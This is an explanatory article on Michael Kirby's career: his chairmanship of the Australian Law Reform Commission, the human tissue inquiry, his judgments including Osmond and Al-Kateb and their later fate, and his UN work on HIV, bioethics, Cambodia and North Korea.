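# Michael Kirby's legal career: law reform, judging, international work and the regulation of technology

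## Legal training, early practice and the Australian Law Reform Commission, 1956 to 1984

Michael Kirby (born 18 March 1939) is an Australian lawyer and former judge. In 1975 he became the first chairman of the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a permanent public body that studies areas of federal law at the government's request and advises parliament on how to reform them. He became president of the New South Wales Court of Appeal in 1984 and sat on the High Court of Australia from 1996 until 2009. He has also held many international posts, on subjects from data privacy to human rights in Cambodia and North Korea, several of them while he was a judge.

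His main offices are listed below. The dates of the Australian offices come from two official biographies, the High Court of Australia's *Michael Donald Kirby AC CMG* and the ALRC's *Hon Michael Kirby AC CMG*, which agree.

| Office | Dates |
|---|---|
| Deputy President, Australian Conciliation and Arbitration Commission | 1975–1983 |
| Chairman, Australian Law Reform Commission | 1975–1984 |
| Chair, expert group on privacy and data flows, Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 1978–1980 |
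| Judge, Federal Court of Australia | 1983–1984 |
| President, New South Wales Court of Appeal | 1984–1996 |
| United Nations Special Representative for Human Rights in Cambodia | 1993–1996 |
| President, Court of Appeal of Solomon Islands | 1995–1996 |
| President, International Commission of Jurists | 1995–1998 |
| Justice, High Court of Australia | 6 February 1996 – 2 February 2009 |
| Chair, United Nations commission of inquiry on North Korea | 2013–2014 |

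Australia has state courts and federal courts. In New South Wales, a civil case starts in one of several trial courts, depending on its size, and the losing side may take it to the Court of Appeal, the state's highest court for civil appeals. The Federal Court deals with disputes under federal law. The High Court, which has seven justices, is the final court of appeal from both systems and also decides constitutional questions. A litigant usually needs the High Court's permission to appeal to it. Until Kirby's time, some litigants could appeal further, to the Privy Council in London. A federal statute of July 1975 ended those appeals from the High Court, with a few exceptions, and the Australia Acts of 1986 ended them from the state courts.

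### University and practice

Kirby went to state schools in Sydney and entered the University of Sydney in 1956. He took four degrees there: arts in 1959, law in 1962, economics in 1965 and a master's in law, with first-class honours, in 1967. He was also president of the Students' Representative Council in 1962–63 and of the University Union in 1965.

Kirby made his first trip abroad through student politics. In 1963, newly graduated in law, he travelled to Nigeria for the National Union of Australian University Students. People there challenged him about Australia's treatment of its Aboriginal people and about the White Australia policy, the immigration rules that had kept most non-Europeans from settling in the country since 1901. He described the encounter to the judges of Nigeria's Supreme Court in 2012, in a speech reprinted in The Federation Press's anthology of his papers. The anthology's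 editor calls it an epiphany that affected his views from then on, but that judgement was made almost fifty years later and his later career may have influenced it.

Kirby trained as an articled clerk (an apprentice solicitor) at M. A. Simon and Co., a small Sydney firm, where he helped with compensation cases for plaintiffs. From 1962 to 1967 he worked as a solicitor at Hickson, Lakeman and Holcombe on insurance litigation and property disputes, and studied economics in the evenings. He later traced his view of insurers and insurance law to those years, and insurance contracts became one of the Law Reform Commission's larger subjects under him. In 1967 he moved to the New South Wales Bar, the branch of the profession that specialises in arguing cases in court.

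He argued some of them before the Australian Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, a federal tribunal that settled labour disputes. After a hearing in Melbourne, the presiding judge, John Moore, called him in and asked on the minister's behalf whether he would accept a seat on it. Kirby's clerk told him he could not refuse. Kirby accepted, although a friend at the Bar warned him that the job would be "a legal siding", where he would sit frustrated and never be heard from again, as he recalled to Neilson (2019) in *Michael Kirby's 'lasting contribution' to law*.

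The Judicial Integrity Group's *The Hon. Michael Donald Kirby* dates his appointment to 1974, but the High Court and the ALRC both give 1975. The official date of 1975 is the better one to use, though the offer may well have come late in 1974. By his own account he already held the post on 4 February 1975, and he did not turn 36 until 18 March, so he was 35 whichever year is used, not 38 as is sometimes stated.

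### How the Law Reform Commission worked

Soon after Kirby started at the tribunal, the government moved him to a new national law reform commission. Lionel Murphy, Attorney-General in Gough Whitlam's Labor government, had introduced a bill for the commission in 1973, following the model Leslie Scarman had established in England in 1965. Murphy wanted "an expert body, working full-time on the task" and at a distance from daily politics, and every party in parliament supported him. The Act came into force on 1 January 1975, and Kirby and three academics took office as the first members on 4 February. When the government at once sent them an urgent inquiry into the police, it made Kirby full-time chairman and released him from his tribunal duties. He kept the title of Deputy President until 1983.

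Most of what follows about the Commission's methods comes from Kirby's *ALRC at 50* (2025), an anniversary address. Kirby has more reason than anyone to think well of those methods, but he is quite specific about who resisted them and why.

The Commission began an inquiry when the Attorney-General gave it a reference, a formal instruction to study a named subject. It therefore depended on the government of the day. In November 1975 the Governor-General dismissed Whitlam, and Malcolm Fraser's conservative coalition won the election that followed. The change of government seemed likely to end the Commission, and many law reformers were gloomy. But Fraser's Attorney-General, Robert Ellicott, gave the Commission most of the references that made its reputation. Kirby concluded that it had to stay neutral and on good terms with whoever held office.

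The next stage was research, in which a commissioner took charge of each reference with help from staff lawyers, part-time commissioners and outside consultants. The consultants were judges, academics and specialist practitioners, most of whom worked without a fee and had no vote on the result. Kirby had first proposed basing the commission in Canberra, near the departments and the official drafters, but Clarrie Harders, the head of the Attorney-General's Department, talked him out of it. Harders said that the minister would have enlarged the department if he had wanted more advisers in Canberra, and that the point of a commission was to bring in advice from elsewhere. The commissioners chose Sydney instead.

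The commissioners then consulted the public, which was their greatest departure from the English model. Law reform bodies had generally consulted experts. Kirby's Commission also held public hearings, at least on subjects such as privacy and Aboriginal customary law, where it thought ordinary people had something to contribute. Some submissions added little, as he concedes, but the hearings brought in facts that the experts had missed and created an expectation that something would come of the inquiry. Politicians noticed this, and not all of them liked it. When Peter Durack, who succeeded Ellicott, gave the Commission a dry reference on the immunity of foreign states, he remarked, "Now let us see if Kirby can secure publicity about that one." James Crawford, the commissioner in charge and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, easily found the human stories in it. In the ALRC's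 tribute to Kirby on his retirement from the High Court, David Weisbrot, a later president of the Commission, singled out broad consultation as Kirby's mark on the institution.

The Commission's final report on an inquiry normally included a draft bill. Official parliamentary drafters resented the competition, and few other people could do the work, so the Commission relied on a few veterans, especially John Ewens, a long-serving First Parliamentary Counsel. Kirby gives two reasons for including a bill. A recommendation in general prose can stay vague, whereas readers can test every sentence of a bill. A minister who receives only prose must also find someone to draft the bill, and the government's own urgent bills would always take priority.

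Each report went to the Attorney-General and to parliament, but the Commission could not make the government act on it. Kirby still regarded this as the weak point thirty years later. In remarks that the ALRC (2005) published, he called the lack of any sure way to get governments to attend to law reform reports an "institutional defect" of Australian democracy. In place of a procedure, the early Commission had friends in parliament, among them the Liberal senator Alan Missen. Gareth Evans, one of the founding commissioners, proved even more useful when he became Attorney-General in 1983. He telephoned Kirby at once to ask which reports were ready to turn into law.

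### The human tissue inquiry

The Commission completed the whole process fastest in its inquiry into transplants. Surgeons had been transplanting kidneys since the early 1950s, and in December 1967 Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in South Africa. His patient died of pneumonia eighteen days later, but successful operations soon followed, as did worldwide controversy. In July 1976 the Attorney-General asked the Commission to prepare a law on transplants by 30 June 1977 for the Australian Capital Territory, the district around Canberra, for which the federal government was responsible. Kirby (2008) called the timetable "heroic" in *The Fundamental Problem of Regulating Technology*. The Commission issued one consultation paper in 1976 and another in 1977, and finished on time.

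Several of the choices before the Commission concerned consent. It had to choose between an opt-in law, under which doctors may take tissue from a body only if there was agreement, and an opt-out law, under which they may take it unless there was an objection. Children were a harder case, because a child may be the best available donor for a sick brother or sister but too young to make most legal decisions. The Commission had to decide whether such a child could agree to donate, and with what safeguards. Prisoners and other dependent people raised a similar doubt, since they may not feel free to refuse. The commissioners also had to decide whether to forbid payment for organs, whether surgeons could use bodies in a coroner's custody, and whether blood needed its own rules.

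The definition of death was the most basic question, because a surgeon may remove a vital organ only from someone who is already dead. Machines can keep a patient's blood circulating after the brain has permanently stopped working. If death means that the heart has stopped, a surgeon who removes that patient's heart kills the patient. The Commission recommended a definition based on the brain, and legislation to regulate donation by both the living and the dead. According to the ALRC's *Human tissue transplants*, the Transplantation and Anatomy Act 1978 carried out the Commission's recommendations for the Capital Territory and defined death as the irreversible loss of brain function. The Act also dealt with post-mortem examinations and the use of bodies in schools of anatomy.

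The Commission had no power to bind the states, which could have ignored a law for one small territory. But all of them copied it within eight years of the report, as did the Northern Territory. The Northern Territory and Queensland passed their versions in 1979, Victoria and Western Australia in 1982, New South Wales and South Australia in 1983, and Tasmania in 1985. Kirby describes this as happening "soon", though that is less accurate for Tasmania. The draft bill must have helped, since it gave the legislatures a text to copy as well as a policy.

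The commissioners deliberately left out in vitro fertilisation, although they knew that doctors were close to achieving it in humans and said in the report that it might happen within two or three years. (Louise Brown, the first child conceived in this way, was born in England in 1978.) It was doubtful whether the subject fell within the reference. More importantly, they thought that creating an embryo, particularly with donated sperm, raised different kinds of issues from moving a kidney from one person to another, so rules written for organs would not fit and in vitro fertilisation needed its own reference. They also left out transplants of foetal tissue, which "right to life" groups were already asking to have banned.

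This caution leaves doctors and patients without rules while a technique is new. Kirby has defended it by pointing to how quickly the debate changed. In 1976 people were debating the ethics of fertilising a woman's egg with her own husband's sperm. Next they worried about donors, and by 2008 they were arguing about access for single people and same-sex couples. A statute passed in 1977 might have settled in law a question that people no longer debated. Victoria legislated on in vitro fertilisation in 1984 and replaced that Act in 1995. South Australia legislated in 1988 and Western Australia in 1991.

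The transplant laws have aged as well. Each state has amended its own Act, and the Acts have drifted apart since the model of 1977, as the lawyers Read, Dimes Letters and Moriarty (2026) describe in *Human tissue laws in Australia*. In February 2025 the federal Attorney-General, with the agreement of all the state and territory governments, referred the subject back to the Commission. By the time the Commission published a discussion paper in November 2025, it had held more than 40 consultations and received more than 100 submissions, according to QLS Proctor's *Call out for input into human tissue law reform* (2025). Read and colleagues report that the paper proposed a single national scheme, a national regulator and an updated definition of death. Updating the definition reopens the central decision of 1977. The Commission's current president, Bromberg (2025), explained in *The Challenge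 of AI for Law Reform and the Legal Profession* that doctors can now do far more to keep organs healthy after a donor has died, which has raised the question of whether the law should define death differently.

The government extended the deadline for the final report from August to 25 September 2026, which made 25 November the last day for tabling it in parliament (ALRC, *Review of Human Tissue Laws*, 2025). The Commission's website still listed the inquiry as current on 17 November. That day parliament received the ALRC's separate report on surrogacy, *Enhancing Responsible Access* (2026). Kirby's commissioners had declined to examine this part of the field, but it eventually got its own reference.

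### What became of the other reports

Besides human tissue, Ellicott's list included privacy, Aboriginal customary laws, the sentencing of federal offenders, insolvency and consumer debt, insurance contracts, and the compulsory acquisition of land. Other references under Kirby covered police powers, drink-driving, foreign state immunity and the law of evidence. He has said that a major focus of the early work was people who usually lose out in the legal system, including Aboriginal Australians and those accused of crimes. In a 2000 speech, he said he regretted not having done more for homosexuals at the Commission. He lived with a male partner throughout those years, and New South Wales did not reform its criminal law on homosexuality until 1984, the year he left the Commission.

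Kirby (2017), in *The Past, Present and Future of Institutional Law Reform in Australia*, claimed that full-time commissions had a "generally good strike rate" for getting their proposals made into law, but gave no figure. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because the fates of the individual reports were so mixed.

The first report, on complaints against police, went to parliament in August 1975, six months after the commissioners took office. According to the ALRC's summary of the report, the government accepted most of it and put it into a bill for a new national police force. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved that November, and the next government changed the policy. Amendments to the federal Bankruptcy Act adopted some of the proposals in the 1977 report on small debtors. South Australia passed a statute based on others in 1978, but left it for years without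 bringing it into force.

The larger reports did better but took longer. When Evans telephoned in 1983, Kirby named insurance contracts and privacy. The first led to the Insurance Contracts Act 1984. The Commission completed its main privacy report in December 1983, and parliament passed the Privacy Act in 1988. The privacy inquiry also took Kirby to Paris to chair the OECD's expert group. The evidence project, which Commissioner Tim Smith ran, was still at the interim report stage when Kirby left. It later led to the Uniform Evidence Act that most Australian jurisdictions now apply. The High Court acted before parliament on Aboriginal law. Kirby had asked in a radio talk in January 1980 whether Australia should recognise tribal laws, and the court did so in its 1992 *Mabo* decision, but only for title to land.

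The Commission's recommendations often became law, sometimes in full and sometimes only after many years, and its chairman shares the credit with others. Smith and Crawford led major inquiries, and Ewens drafted bills. Without Ellicott and Evans, the Commission would have had much less to investigate and would have achieved much less.

A friend had warned Kirby that the arbitration tribunal could be a "legal siding". He did not stay there long enough to test the warning, but it would have fitted the Law Reform Commission at least as well. Kirby found many judges and practising lawyers hostile or indifferent to law reform, and one New South Wales judge used his retirement speech to list law reformers with journalists among his "pet hates". As chairman, Kirby could not choose his subjects or enact his conclusions. The Commission was an odd place for a barrister who wanted to be a judge to spend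 nine years, but it gave him a national audience and a working acquaintance with ministers of both parties, which few judges of his age had. He was appointed to the Federal Court in 1983, while still chairman, and left the Commission the following year to become President of the New South Wales Court of Appeal.

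## Judging in the New South Wales Court of Appeal and the High Court, 1984 to 2009

Three judges usually hear each case in the Court of Appeal, and its President is the senior judge. Kirby was President for eleven and a half years, and during the last few he also worked for the United Nations in Cambodia. The Federation Press reprints his farewell speech of 1996 and the speech he gave four days later, when he joined the High Court as its fortieth justice.

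People seldom pay to appeal a point that is already settled, so appellate judges spend much of their time on unclear law. Kirby had a fairly definite method for such cases and defended it more openly than most judges do.

### How he decided unclear cases

Kirby set out much of the method in his dissent in *Al-Kateb v Godwin* (2004), a High Court case about immigration detention. He began with the text. If the Constitution or a valid statute was clear, a judge had to apply it, whatever the judge thought of the result.

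If a statute's words left room for doubt, Kirby considered its purpose. This approach, called purposive interpretation, means reading a statute in the light of its aim, history and context, not its literal words alone. The court works out the purpose objectively from the statute and its setting, not from what individual members of parliament knew or wanted when they voted. This approach was orthodox by 2004, and Kirby gave some of the credit to Justice Michael McHugh, who had argued for it in a 1987 dissent when both men sat in the Court of Appeal.

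Kirby next considered precedent. The Court of Appeal must follow the High Court, while the High Court can overrule its own decisions but does so reluctantly. Where the text and binding authority left a choice, he considered policy, by which he meant the consequences of each possible rule and its fit with the wider principles of the law. Finally, he looked to international human rights law. This order was only rough. Context affected how he read the words from the start, and he treated old common law presumptions, such as the presumption in favour of personal liberty, as part of the law he was applying.

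The objection to judges weighing policy is that they are then making law, which is parliament's job. Kirby answered it in the Hamlyn Lectures, a British series on law for a general audience, which he gave at the University of Exeter in November 2003. He agreed that a judge must not pursue a personal programme "and hang the law". But he thought it equally wrong, and futile, to pretend that judges could settle new problems by applying logic to the words of earlier judges who had never faced them. Judges had always made law, as the common law suggests, since they built most of it case by case. In *Al-Kateb* he added that they do so only "in a confined and restricted way". It is hard to say how confined, and Kirby had faced that difficulty within months of becoming President.

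### Osmond and the duty to give reasons

Osmond, a New South Wales public servant, applied for promotion to chairman of the local land boards, but the post went to someone else. He appealed to the Public Service Board, which heard the appeal, dismissed it and refused to give reasons. The statute did not require the Board to give them, and English and Australian courts had generally held that the common law did not either.

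In *Osmond v Public Service Board* (1984), Kirby and Justice Priestley decided for Osmond, with Justice Glass dissenting. Kirby started from the accepted rule that an official given power over other people by parliament must use it fairly and within the law. Someone who gets no reasons cannot tell whether the official did so, and a court reviewing the decision may not be able to tell either. Kirby therefore held that the duty to act fairly would normally include a duty to give reasons, especially where a lack of reasons would frustrate an appeal or a review.

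He also drew on legislation from other parliaments, including a 1977 federal statute that gave people a right to written reasons for many federal decisions. Kirby knew the federal system well because, as chairman of the Law Reform Commission, he had sat on the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on it. New South Wales had no equivalent, but he thought its common law could develop in the same direction.

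The High Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1986. Chief Justice Gibbs found overwhelming authority against a general duty. *Reasons for administrative decisions* (Pittard, 2012) quotes his statement that the rules of natural justice exist to secure "fairness in the making of a decision". Gibbs could not see how anything done after a decision could affect that fairness. He did not accept that statutes passed in other places had altered the common law of New South Wales, and he thought that if policy called for a new rule, parliament should make it. The court left open whether a duty might arise in exceptional cases.

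Gibbs's argument about timing is not very persuasive, since an official who knows he will have to explain a decision has a reason to take more care over it. His argument about parliament is much stronger. A general duty to give reasons takes time and money across the whole public service, and a legislature can choose which decisions justify it. The federal parliament had done that, with a list of exemptions. Kirby had spent nine years at a commission whose proposals could wait years for a minister's attention, and this may have made him less willing to leave the matter to parliament.

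The High Court restated the 1986 rule in *Wingfoot v Kocak* in 2013, as Mondaq's *Everything happens for a reason* (2013) reported. Administrators still have no general duty to give reasons unless a statute requires it. But many statutes now do, including a New South Wales Act of 1997 covering decisions that a tribunal can review. Canada's Supreme Court recognised a common law duty in some circumstances in 1999. Kirby lost the argument about the common law in Australia, but Australians now have much of what he wanted for Osmond through legislation.

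### The Bangalore Principles

In *Osmond* Kirby had little answer to the charge that his policy was only his own preference. Four years later he found a standard that other people had written, in international human rights law. In February 1988 he attended a meeting in Bangalore, India, on how national courts could use that law. P. N. Bhagwati, a former chief justice of India, had convened the meeting, and most of the judges and lawyers there came from Commonwealth countries.

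In Australia, as in Britain, a treaty does not become part of domestic law when the government ratifies it. Parliament must first pass a statute. The meeting's conclusions, the Bangalore Principles of 1988, left that rule in place. But they held that a judge may take account of a country's international obligations, even those that parliament has not enacted, to resolve an ambiguity or uncertainty in a constitution, a statute or the common law. If national law is clear and conflicts with the obligation, the judge must apply national law. (The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, of 2002, are a separate document about judges' ethics.)

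Kirby published the Principles in the *Australian Law Journal* that year and based his own interpretive principle on them, that international human rights law may guide the reading of Australian law where its meaning is open. This was not especially radical for statutes or the common law. The High Court had long presumed that parliament does not intend its statutes to breach international law, and in *Mabo* in 1992, Justice Brennan called international law a legitimate influence on the common law. The dispute was over applying the principle to the Constitution, which Kirby did from 1997.

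Australia has no national bill of rights, and Kirby accepted that protecting rights could bring judges into conflict with elected government. He told a conference in Hong Kong in 1991 that judges must protect individuals and minorities even where this "may frustrate the achievement of the democratic will". The Federation Press reprints the paper.

### Indefinite immigration detention

Ahmed Ali Al-Kateb was a stateless Palestinian born in Kuwait in 1976. He reached Australia by boat in December 2000 without a passport or visa, and officials detained him. The government refused him a protection visa, and his court challenge failed in May 2002. That August he wrote to the Minister asking to leave. Officials tried but failed to find a country that would take him. A Federal Court judge found no real prospect of removing him in the reasonably foreseeable future, but held that his detention was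 still lawful.

Three sections of the Migration Act 1958 governed his case. They required officers to detain a non-citizen who had no visa and to hold him until he was removed, deported or granted a visa. Officers also had to remove him "as soon as reasonably practicable", but Parliament had not provided for someone who could not be removed.

*Al-Kateb* raised two issues in the High Court. The first was whether the Act, properly read, required Al-Kateb's detention to continue. Justices McHugh, Hayne, Callinan and Heydon held that it did, with Chief Justice Gleeson and Justices Gummow and Kirby dissenting. The second was whether the Constitution allowed such a law. The same four held that it did, and Gummow held that it did not. Gleeson and Kirby did not need to decide the second issue because they read the Act as not authorising the detention.

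The majority treated the word "until" as decisive and held that detention lasted until one of the listed events occurred, however long that took. McHugh called Al-Kateb's position "tragic" but found the words too clear to qualify. Gummow replied that the detention was for the purpose of removal, so the duty to detain ended once removal was no longer a realistic prospect. Gleeson reached the same result by applying an old presumption that parliament does not take away basic liberties unless it says so unmistakably. He would not read into the Act an implied power to hold a harmless man, possibly for life.

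Kirby agreed with Gummow and added arguments from the common law's presumption in favour of liberty and from Australia's obligations under international law, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He also relied on three foreign cases, in which the United States Supreme Court, an English judge and the Privy Council, on appeal from Hong Kong, had each read a detention power as limited when the detainee could not be removed within a reasonable time. McHugh answered that those courts were reading different statutes and had not considered the Australian Constitution. Kirby accepted this, but thought the cases showed how judges in the common law tradition should approach a claim to unlimited executive detention.

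Kirby also wrote that both the Constitution and the Act should be read in the light of these values. McHugh spent a dozen paragraphs on the point and called the claim about the Constitution "heretical". He noted that most international rules date from after 1900, when the Constitution was enacted. He argued that such a rule adds nothing if it matches what the Constitution already meant, and that a judge who uses one that doesn't match has changed the Constitution. Section 128 allows changes only by referendum, with a majority of voters nationally and a majority of the states.

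McHugh also argued, perhaps more convincingly, that a treaty rule read into the Constitution would bind every later parliament. Parliament can override the presumption about statutes by passing a clear enough statute, but it cannot override the Constitution. The executive government makes treaties, and Australia was already party to about 900 in the mid-1990s. McHugh was not hostile to a bill of rights, and thought many people would consider it fair to criticise Australia for lacking one, but he insisted that the voters had to adopt it.

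Kirby replied that McHugh's argument would also rule out earlier changes in how the High Court read the Constitution. The Court had made such changes in major cases in 1920 and 1956 without a referendum, and McHugh himself had helped to find rights in the Constitution that would have astonished its founders. McHugh also accepted that political, social and economic developments since 1900 could help judges interpret the text. Kirby could not see why the growth of human rights law since 1945 was different. The leading authority against him dated from April 1945, before the United Nations existed. He proposed that judges use international law as a source of principles that could influence them, not as a set of binding rules.

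This is a good answer to the argument from section 128, at least for judges who accept that the Constitution's meaning can develop, but a weaker one to the argument about binding parliament. Kirby's safeguard was that clear words always prevail, but terms such as "aliens" and "judicial power" are rarely clear, so the safeguard would not often apply. *Al-Kateb* also did not test his principle much, because Gummow and Gleeson reached the same result without it.

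### What the High Court overruled in 2023

Kirby predicted that later generations would view attempts to shut international law out of Australian law with "curiosity and embarrassment". The result in *Al-Kateb* lasted nineteen years, until the High Court decided *NZYQ v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). NZYQ is the court's pseudonym for a stateless Rohingya man from Myanmar who had arrived by boat in 2012. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to a sexual offence against a child, and when he left prison on parole in 2018 officials put him in immigration detention. Australia could not send him back to Myanmar, where he had a well-founded fear of persecution. The best prospect of resettling him elsewhere was an American official's promise to "have a hard look" at his case. On 8 November 2023 the court ordered his release, and all seven justices supported the order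 in the reasons they published later that month.

The court treated the two parts of *Al-Kateb* separately. It refused to reopen the majority's reading of the Migration Act, from which Kirby had dissented. Parliament had amended the Act in 2005 and 2021 on the assumption that this reading was correct, and a majority of the court had endorsed the main reasoning behind it in another case in 2021.

The court did overrule the constitutional part. It relied on *Lim*, a 1992 decision about the separation of powers. Under the Constitution only courts may punish people for crimes, so detention by the executive counts as punishment, and is invalid, unless it is reasonably capable of being seen as necessary for a legitimate non-punitive purpose. For non-citizens, the recognised purposes are considering an application to stay and carrying out a removal. Detention cannot serve the second purpose if there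 is no real prospect of removal in the reasonably foreseeable future. The government proposed another purpose, separating the man from the Australian community, but the court rejected this as circular because the detention itself was the separation. Justice Edelman, whose reasoning differed slightly, accepted that keeping people available for removal was a legitimate purpose but found indefinite detention disproportionate to it.

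*NZYQ* undid the result of *Al-Kateb* without adopting Kirby's reasoning. The justices did not use his interpretive principle, and they mentioned him only in recording how the court had divided in 2004. Kirby had come close to their reasoning when he wrote that executive detention can turn into punishment "in a comparatively short time". But he cited *Lim* for that as well, and it was Gummow who developed the argument and decided the point. Kirby's reading of the Act is still not the law. As Caristo explains in *Indefinite detention no more*, the detention provisions are invalid only as they apply to people with no real prospect of removal. A person released on this ground gains no right to stay, and officials may detain him again if a country agrees to take him.

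### Dissent and the charge of activism

Kirby often dissented, as he did in *Al-Kateb*. Andrew Lynch and George Williams, academics who compiled yearly statistics on the High Court, found that he dissented in nearly 40 per cent of the matters he sat on in 2004, almost twice the rate of any colleague. In constitutional cases he dissented more than half the time. Journalists and lawyers began calling him "the Great Dissenter".

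Lynch and Williams counted a judge as dissenting if he disagreed with any of the court's orders. A judge who supported the orders for different reasons counted as agreeing. Kirby wrote separately but agreed with the result in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), on internet defamation, and *Stevens v Sony* (2005), on copy protection, so neither counts as a dissent. The percentages therefore understate how often he reasoned alone. They also give equal weight to disagreements over minor orders and over a person's liberty.

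Lynch and Williams noted that his level of disagreement was particularly high in 2004, so the figures for that year should not be treated as typical of his thirteen years on the court. But they also concluded that he had long since passed every other justice in the court's history in how often he dissented, and they expected him to remain an outsider.

Kirby answered that "on their own, statistics tell little", and that a reader also needed to know what the disagreements were about and who was in the majority. The High Court chooses most of its appeals and usually takes those in which lower courts or good lawyers have already disagreed, so a fair amount of dissent is natural. Some dissents later become law. But Kirby's colleagues heard the same kind of case and dissented about half as often, so the selection of cases does not explain why he dissented more than they did. The explanation must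 lie in his approach to the law, in theirs, or in both.

His critics blamed his approach. Dyson Heydon, then a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, made the best-known attack on judicial activism in a 2002 speech, linking it to the death of the rule of law. He used the term for judges changing the law to fit their own views of policy, when their duty is to apply it. People need to be able to find out what the law is before they act, and they cannot vote a judge out. The government appointed Heydon to the High Court the following year, and he was one of the four judges in the *Al-Kateb* majority.

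Kirby dismissed "judicial activism" as code language that conservative commentators mostly applied to people and decisions they disliked. He had been less wary of the term in 1997, when he told the Bar Association of India that he approved of a kind of activism "often in tune with the deeply felt emotions of ordinary citizens". That is an odd standard for a judge who believed in protecting minorities from popular feeling. His Hamlyn Lectures gave a more careful defence.

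The charge fits some of his decisions better than others. *Osmond* is a reasonable example, since Kirby announced a general duty against the weight of authority and the High Court said he should have left the matter to parliament. His use of international law to interpret the Constitution is another, for anyone who accepts McHugh's view of section 128. His vote in *Al-Kateb* is a poor example, because he read an Act narrowly to protect a man's liberty, as judges had done for centuries, and the Chief Justice voted with him.

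Frequent dissent also had a practical drawback. A High Court judge needs three colleagues to form a majority on a full bench of seven, and one who writes alone may lose the chance to persuade them to accept a smaller change. In 2009, the year he retired, Kirby conceded that he may not always have worked hard enough for consensus.

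## International commissions and United Nations work

Kirby's international posts were more like the Law Reform Commission than a court, because he could recommend action to states but not order it. On expert groups he helped to draft standards, which a body such as UNESCO might adopt and governments might then follow. As a United Nations envoy he visited Cambodia, dealt with its government and reported on the country. In 2013 he became chair of a commission of inquiry, a temporary body that the UN appointed to establish facts about alleged grave violations of rights in North Korea.

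He held many other international posts, including chair of the OECD's expert groups on privacy and data security. The Judicial Integrity Group also lists his service on an International Labour Organization commission on freedom of association, on the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, and as chair of Malawi's constitutional conference in 1994. From 1995 to 1998 he was president of the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva organisation of judges and lawyers that campaigns for the rule of law. He encouraged it to treat sexuality as a human rights question.

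### HIV and the law

Kirby took up the subject of AIDS in the 1980s, when doctors had no effective treatment and some governments were turning to compulsory testing, quarantine and bans on infected travellers. He was then President of the Court of Appeal, and traditionalists disapproved of judges who spoke on matters outside the law. The editor of The Federation Press's anthology, who worked for him in 1991, remembered his public talk that year on AIDS and bereavement as exciting and brave.

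From 1988 to 1992 he sat on the Global Commission on AIDS, which advised the World Health Organization. He often argued that, paradoxically, the law could slow the epidemic by protecting the people most likely to be infected. People who may lose their jobs or go to prison after a positive test have a good reason not to take one, and people who don't know they are infected are more likely to infect others. This argument could persuade a health minister who had no interest in human rights. But it rests on a prediction about behaviour, and it would give the minister no reason to drop a coercive measure that did reduce infections.

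Kirby later chaired an expert group on HIV and human rights for UNAIDS and the UN's human rights office, which produced guidelines for governments in 1996. After he retired from the High Court, he joined the Global Commission on HIV and the Law, which the UN Development Programme convened in 2010 under Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil. In its 2012 report, the commission called on governments to repeal laws against consensual gay sex and adult sex work, and to stop prosecuting people for exposing others to HIV unless they transmitted it deliberately. Several countries have since repealed laws against gay sex, mostly because of local campaigners and judges, and the commission's contribution is hard to determine.

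### The UNESCO declaration on bioethics

Kirby was a member of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts. According to the Judicial Integrity Group, he chaired the group that drafted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights. Government experts revised the committee's draft at two meetings in 2005, and UNESCO's member states adopted the revised text that October. The declaration is not a treaty and creates no legal duties.

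Consent had been the main difficulty in Kirby's 1977 human tissue inquiry, and the Declaration covers it in some detail. Under Article 6, a doctor should treat a patient only with the patient's prior, free and informed consent, which the patient may withdraw at any time without penalty. Researchers need the individual's express consent, which the agreement of community leaders cannot replace. Under Article 7, researchers should normally include people who are unable to consent only if the research may directly benefit their health and people who can consent could not take part instead. Research without such a benefit is allowed only by exception and at minimal risk.

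Article 2 of the Declaration recognises the freedom of research and the benefits of new technology, provided that scientists respect human dignity and human rights. Under Article 3, the individual's welfare should come before the sole interest of science or society. Under Article 15, the benefits of research should be shared, particularly with developing countries.

These principles are broad enough for governments with very different medical laws to accept. The Declaration does not define human dignity or settle whether scientists may experiment on embryos, so people on both sides of that dispute can cite it. A declaration negotiated among governments could not be as exact as the Law Reform Commission's draft bills.

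### Cambodia

A UN mission ran Cambodia's transition from civil war and organised an election in May 1993. As it withdrew, the UN set up a human rights office in Phnom Penh, and in November the Secretary-General appointed Kirby as his Special Representative for human rights. Kirby was to keep in contact with the government and the people, guide the office's work and help the government protect rights. He could raise cases with ministers and report publicly to the UN, but he had no power to compel evidence or grant a remedy.

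Kirby had made seven missions to Cambodia by January 1996. He reported progress as well as abuses. The country now had an elected parliament, a constitution that recognised international human rights and a growing number of local rights groups. An envoy also has a practical reason to acknowledge progress where he can, because he needs the government's cooperation on his next visit.

In 1995 Cambodia's National Assembly expelled Sam Rainsy, a former finance minister who had attacked corruption, and the two prime ministers tried unsuccessfully to have the UN office closed. Kirby warned that Cambodia could return to autocracy, but his mandate gave him no means of preventing it. He left the post in 1996. In July 1997 the second prime minister, Hun Sen, removed the first prime minister by force, and he then held power until he passed the office to his son in 2023.

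### The North Korea inquiry

The UN Human Rights Council created the North Korea inquiry on 21 March 2013 and gave it one year. Kirby's fellow commissioners were Sonja Biserko of Serbia and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia, who was already the UN's Special Rapporteur, or independent monitor, on North Korea. The Council named nine areas to investigate, including prison camps, torture, hunger and the abduction of foreigners. It wanted those responsible for abuses held to account, particularly for crimes against humanity, which are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

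The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) records that North Korea announced it would "totally reject and disregard" the Council's resolution. North Korea never answered the commissioners' requests to enter the country. The commissioners also asked to visit the Chinese side of the border, which most people escaping from North Korea cross first. China refused in November 2013 because it objected to UN mandates aimed at single countries.

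The commissioners therefore relied mainly on people who had left North Korea. Kirby had held public hearings at the Law Reform Commission, and he and his colleagues now held them in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington between August and October 2013. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified, and the commission put the recordings and transcripts online. It also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews and received 80 written submissions. Most potential witnesses were afraid that speaking, even in private, would endanger relatives still in North Korea.

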